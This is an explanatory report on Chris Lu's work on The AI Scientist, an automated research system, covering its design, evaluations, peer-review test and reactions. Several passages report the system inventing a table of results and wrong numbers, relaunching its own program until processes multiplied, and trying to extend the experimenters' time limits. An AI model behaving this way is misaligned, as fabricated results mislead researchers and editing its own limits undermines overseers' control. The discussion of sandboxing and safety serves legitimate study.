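The experiments also did not yet test the open-ended process in the preprint's title. The system is designed to add reviews of finished papers to its archive and use them to shape later ideas, so that it builds on its own work. In these runs, however, the team generated ideas without waiting for reviews so that many papers could proceed in parallel.

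### Who did what

The contribution statement in the *Nature* article *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of who did what. It credits Chris Lu with the original idea and structure for The AI Scientist and with the first working system, which showed that a program could produce a paper from end to end. He also designed and ran the evaluations in the preprint and led the development of the template-based version.

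Cong Lu also receives credit for original ideas, including the use of coding agents such as Aider to carry out the research. He wrote core parts of the idea generation, the paper writing and the Automated Reviewer. Lange co-initiated the project, contributed core ideas, and conceived and coded core parts of the Automated Reviewer. Ha and Clune gave overall guidance, and Foerster gave advice and feedback. The statement therefore supports calling Chris Lu the originator of the basic design, but not the sole inventor of the system.

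### Errors and dangers in the authors' own account

The preprint describes the system's failures. The system often produced similar ideas across runs and even across models. It could implement an idea wrongly in ways that were hard to spot, and it ran too few experiments for fair comparisons. Some of its language-model results looked impressive only because the code had leaked the text the model was supposed to predict. It sometimes misjudged which of two numbers was larger, and an early version invented a whole table of results when the prompt called for experiments it had not run. Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the generated papers as hints of ideas worth following up rather than take them at face value.

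In some runs, the system also changed limits that the researchers had set, and they recommended running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted internet access and storage.

The authors' wider concern was misuse. Cheap papers could overwhelm the volunteers who review for conferences, and automated reviews could lower standards and introduce bias, so they wanted clear labels on papers and reviews written largely by AI. They also warned that a similar system with access to a robotic biology laboratory could create a dangerous virus or poison that its overseer did not intend, and that one working on software could create malware. They called on the field to immediately prioritize learning how to keep such exploration safe.

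### An independent evaluation

Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist as "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery". In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested that claim outside the areas its makers had chosen. They asked the system to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate, set it up with GPT-4o, one dataset of film ratings and a simple recommendation algorithm.

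They had expected to give the system only a prompt, but they spent about 15 hours writing a template in the required format. They saw this requirement as a significant limit on the system's autonomy. They supplied two ideas, and the system generated ten more. It classified all twelve as novel, although several were well-known techniques.

Coding errors stopped five of the twelve experiments (42%). In the preprint, a similar share (38%) of the ideas that passed the novelty check did not get through their experiments. The other seven experiments led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system was supposed to compare several settings but used the same one throughout, and it never reran the standard method for comparison. The papers had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 total references dated from 2020 or later.

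The built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed their most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. This small sample suggests that the reviewer was strict but poor at telling good papers from bad.

Beel and colleagues were still impressed by the price. Each paper took about $6 in model fees and 3.5 hours of human work, and they compared the quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They tested only one template and one dataset, and they used GPT-4o, although Claude had written better papers in the preprint. The failure rates may therefore not apply to other fields or models. The novelty errors are more general, since they probably come from the system's search method, which matches keywords and does not build up an understanding of the literature.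 They published the evaluation in *SIGIR Forum* in June 2025.

Lu and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply, though they list the evaluation among the references of *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). Their later changes address several of the evaluation's criticisms. The template-free version writes its own starting code, repeats experiments to measure variation in the results, and checks its figures with a model that can interpret images. But in *Nature*, Lu and colleagues list underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

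## OpenAI and the published AI Scientist, October 2024 to December 2026

Lu joined OpenAI two months after Sakana released the first version of The AI Scientist. According to a March 2026 copy of his home page, his work there "focuses on accelerating open-ended systems and automated AI research". The page does not list any OpenAI projects or papers.

OpenAI aims to build a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Chiang's notes on a podcast interview with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. Chiang also writes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already does most of the coding inside the company. Lu's home page does not connect his work with either target.

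The research he has published since the move comes from earlier collaborations. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* is by Akarsh Kumar, Lu, David Ha, Phillip Isola and others. Isola also co-authored Lu's 2019 paper on self-assembling limbs. Artificial life researchers build simulations that produce lifelike behaviour, and have mostly found the interesting ones by hand. The paper uses large pre-trained models to search for them instead.

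*Nature* received the article on The AI Scientist in July 2025 and published it online on March 25, 2026. The article lists Lu's affiliations as Sakana AI and Oxford. Its competing-interests statement identifies him as a Sakana employee or consultant but does not mention OpenAI, although he had worked there since 2024 and the system relies partly on OpenAI's models.

### The template-free version

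The first AI Scientist needed people to write a working program for it to modify. The template-free version, released in April 2025, starts from a broad topic. OpenAI's o3 model drafts proposals resembling paper abstracts, searches the literature, and revises them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then writes the code from scratch, usually using public datasets from Hugging Face.

Yutaro Yamada of Sakana coded the core of this version, including its search method, according to the contribution statement in *Nature*. Lu had led the template-based version.

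The experiments go through four stages:

| Stage | Work | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a simple version of the idea running | A basic prototype works |
| 2. Tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training settles and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| 3. Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
| 4. Ablation | Remove or change parts of the method to see what each contributes | The computing budget runs out |

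Within each stage the system searches a tree. Every node is one attempt at an experiment, with its plan, code, results and figures. Lu and colleagues describe the cycle like this:

1. Claude writes a plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code for up to an hour.
2. If the code crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the node as buggy.
3. If the code works, the system plots the results, and GPT-4o, which can interpret images, inspects the plots. A missing legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy.
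4. The system picks several nodes to extend. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy one to repair. Otherwise it picks a working one to improve, and GPT-4o judges which looks most promising.
5. Claude writes a new version of each chosen node, and all the new experiments run at the same time.

When a stage ends, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage grows from there.

The template-based version ran its experiments one after another, so a bad start could ruin the whole project. A tree search can go back and continue from a different branch. Some nodes rerun an experiment with new random seeds, and others combine those runs into a mean and standard deviation. Lu's earlier searches maximised a number, such as an agent's final return. Step 4 is the weak point here because it relies on a language model to assess metrics, training behaviour and the look of the plots, and a misreading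 sends the search in the wrong direction.

In one run, the system studied shortcuts, where a network learns an easy but misleading cue. It built a set of handwritten digits whose colours revealed the correct answer, and tested whether slowing the learning of certain weights made the network rely less on colour. Over the following nodes, it fixed a crash, balanced the groups in the data, and added photographs of celebrities and birds. Finally, it varied parts of the method, such as the length of the warm-up period. A whole project, including the paper, takes between several hours and more than 15 hours.

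### Three papers at a workshop

To see how human reviewers would judge the results, the team submitted three papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and limitations of deep learning. The team adapted the system to the workshop by putting that theme in the prompt. They had permission from the conference leadership, the workshop's organisers and the University of British Columbia's ethics board.

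People selected the three papers from a larger output, picking the most promising results at every stage. They chose the final papers for fit with the topic, correct formatting, and code that ran and correctly carried out the idea. Nobody edited the ideas, code or text. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others. This is a fair reason to think the system can write such a paper unaided, but it doesn't show how often it does so, because people had screened out wrong implementations, which are one of its common failures.

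The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing any that might be. One of the three, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33. That put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two did not reach the threshold. As planned, the team withdrew all three, because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for disclosing AI-generated work. The successful paper therefore never got a final decision, though the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

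The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If three papers each had a 70% chance, there would be a 97% chance of at least one being accepted, and the average number accepted would be 2.1. Getting one of three accepted, after people had picked the best, is therefore a below-average result for this workshop. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the same point in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, saying that a mediocre graduate student could do as well.

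The main ICLR conference accepted 32% of submissions that year. The team reviewed its own three papers and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop but none was good enough for the main conference.

Sakana AI calls the successful paper the first fully AI-generated one to pass rigorous human peer review, but that is open to dispute. According to Scientific American, the Autoscience Institute has said that papers by its system got into ICLR workshops earlier. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference. Main proceedings have a higher standard than workshops, but people checked Zochi's results and dealt with the reviewers.

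### How good is the Automated Reviewer?

Three papers are too few to compare models or designs, so the team used the Automated Reviewer for those comparisons. The version in *Nature* runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five separate reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, then a model acting as area chair (the person who settles disagreements between reviewers) combines them into one decision.

Lu and colleagues checked these decisions against the real ones for ICLR papers. They separated papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in the model's training data, from 2025 papers, which came after its knowledge cutoff. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rate on accepted papers and the success rate on rejected papers.

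| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 66% | 73% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 65% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 63% | 52% | 17% |

The small drop after the cutoff suggests that memorised decisions gave the model little help. Although the balanced accuracies are similar, the human committee and the Automated Reviewer tend to make opposite errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, and accepted few of those that the other committee rejected. The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Wrongly accepting papers is the more worrying error for a tool meant to grade machine-written papers. On the older papers, rejecting everything would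 also have given a plain accuracy of 65%.

Sakana's announcement puts more weight on the F1 score, which combines the share of good papers a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.62 on the older ICLR papers, and the human committee scored 0.49 at NeurIPS. But F1 tends to rise when a larger share of the papers are good, and the two conferences had different pools. Random decisions scored 0.47 on the older ICLR papers, almost as high as the human committee's score, so this comparison is a poor reason to think that the machine is the better judge. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the different pools make the comparison inexact.

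This reviewer scored papers higher as the models behind the system got newer, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Release date explained about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Sakana calls this "a clear scaling law", which is too strong, because a scaling law normally predicts performance from a measured quantity such as computing power, and a release date reflects many changes at once. The data also combine the template-based and template-free versions of the system, so some of the rise could come from the new design.

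The team separately tested the effect of computing power by letting the tree grow to more nodes, up to about 30. Scores also rose, but stayed between roughly 3 and 4 out of 10, well below the average for accepted NeurIPS papers.

### Reactions and replies

Scientific American reports that outside researchers gave the *Nature* article a lukewarm reception. Maria Liakata, who works on language processing at Queen Mary University of London, saw no real novelty in the approach. Her criticism is fair for the components, since the models came from other companies and the article itself cites earlier work on searching through programs in this way. But the team added a pipeline that joins the steps from idea to manuscript, and a blind test of its output.

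Jeff Clune, one of the senior authors, called the papers "okay but not great". He found some of the ideas truly creative, but thought the execution was weaker and that the logic and writing did not fit together well across a whole paper. The article is more cautious about creativity and leaves open whether AI systems can make conceptual leaps like the great ones in science.

Lu and his coauthors answer complaints about quality mainly by pointing to the pace of progress. They write that machine learning systems often go from barely working to surprisingly capable within a few years, and cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. They also say that some weaknesses might persist, such as confident errors, which would stop people from trusting the results.

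Their evidence that The AI Scientist itself follows this pattern is that scores rise with newer models, but the Automated Reviewer assigned those scores rather than people.

The volume of AI-written papers would remain a problem even if their quality improved. Clune estimated that the system produced a passable paper for about $140 within 15 hours, and Schneider noted that a graduate student might need a semester for a first workshop paper. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expects AI-written papers to make things much worse for reviewers. The main conference bans purely AI-written submissions and requires authors to disclose how they used AI, but Sui admitted that organisers usually have no reliable way to detect it. Aaron Schein, who helped organise the workshop that took part in the test, thinks nobody can now take away the ability to produce papers with AI.

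Clune agrees about the near future and expects "a lot of slop and garbage", but he predicts that AI systems will eventually be far better at science than people. Liakata would rather have people scrutinise and contribute to the work than leave it to a fully autonomous system.

In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune looks ahead to communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on earlier ones. The 2024 preprint's title already referred to this open-ended process, which Clune still describes as something further research could achieve.

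Lu and his coauthors warn in the article of inflated credentials, ideas reused without credit, lost jobs for scientists, and unethical or dangerous experiments, besides the flood of papers. They call for more research on keeping open-ended exploration by AI safe and in line with human values. Sakana watermarks the generated papers and recommends that others do the same.

### Lu's own statements

Lu has said much less under his own name. His clearest comment related to safety is about the template-based version, which behaved unexpectedly during its experiments. In one run, it added code that relaunched its own program, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of the model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit rather than speed up the code.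 The preprint described this as bypassing the experimenter's constraints, with possible implications for AI safety.

Lu told The Stack, a technology news site, that the model was only trying to fix problems and carry out its ideas, and that "it wasn't aware of the constraints we set on it". He said most of the odd behaviour came from a two-hour limit on each experiment that the prompts never mentioned. When the model hit this limit, it looked for ways around it, such as setting system alarms in Python or trying unsuccessfully to lengthen the timeout.

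The model was therefore probably not defying its instructions, since it had none about time. But the security specialists in the same article were concerned about access, which is a separate problem. Peter Garraghan of Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard compared the risk to that of any system with a large set of privileges. Andrew Bolster of Synopsys recommended isolating and monitoring such agents, as with any untrusted program. A limit is a weak safeguard if a program can edit it, whatever leads to the edit, and the preprint also recommends strict sandboxing.

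Lu also appeared in two episodes of the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in early 2025. The first, in February, was mainly an interview with Foerster. The notes in Metacast's *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (2025) describe Lu as an OpenAI researcher but attribute the episode's views on AI policy to Foerster. These include the argument that open-source AI can lead to responsible, decentralised development, and a warning about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people or machines optimise for it.

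In the second episode, on March 1, Lu spoke alongside Robert Lange and Cong Lu. The Metacast notes mention that Lu had recently completed his doctorate and list chapters on expressing alignment and aesthetics through reward functions, balancing AI knowledge with human understanding, and AI-driven conferences and reviewing. According to VoiceRank's summary, the guests described language models as unusually powerful "mutation operators" for an evolutionary search, because they draw on their training instead of making random changes. They also discussed whether a model's creativity can go beyond recombining its training data. Neither source attributes an answer to Lu in particular.

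Lu does not appear to have published a position of his own on AI risk.
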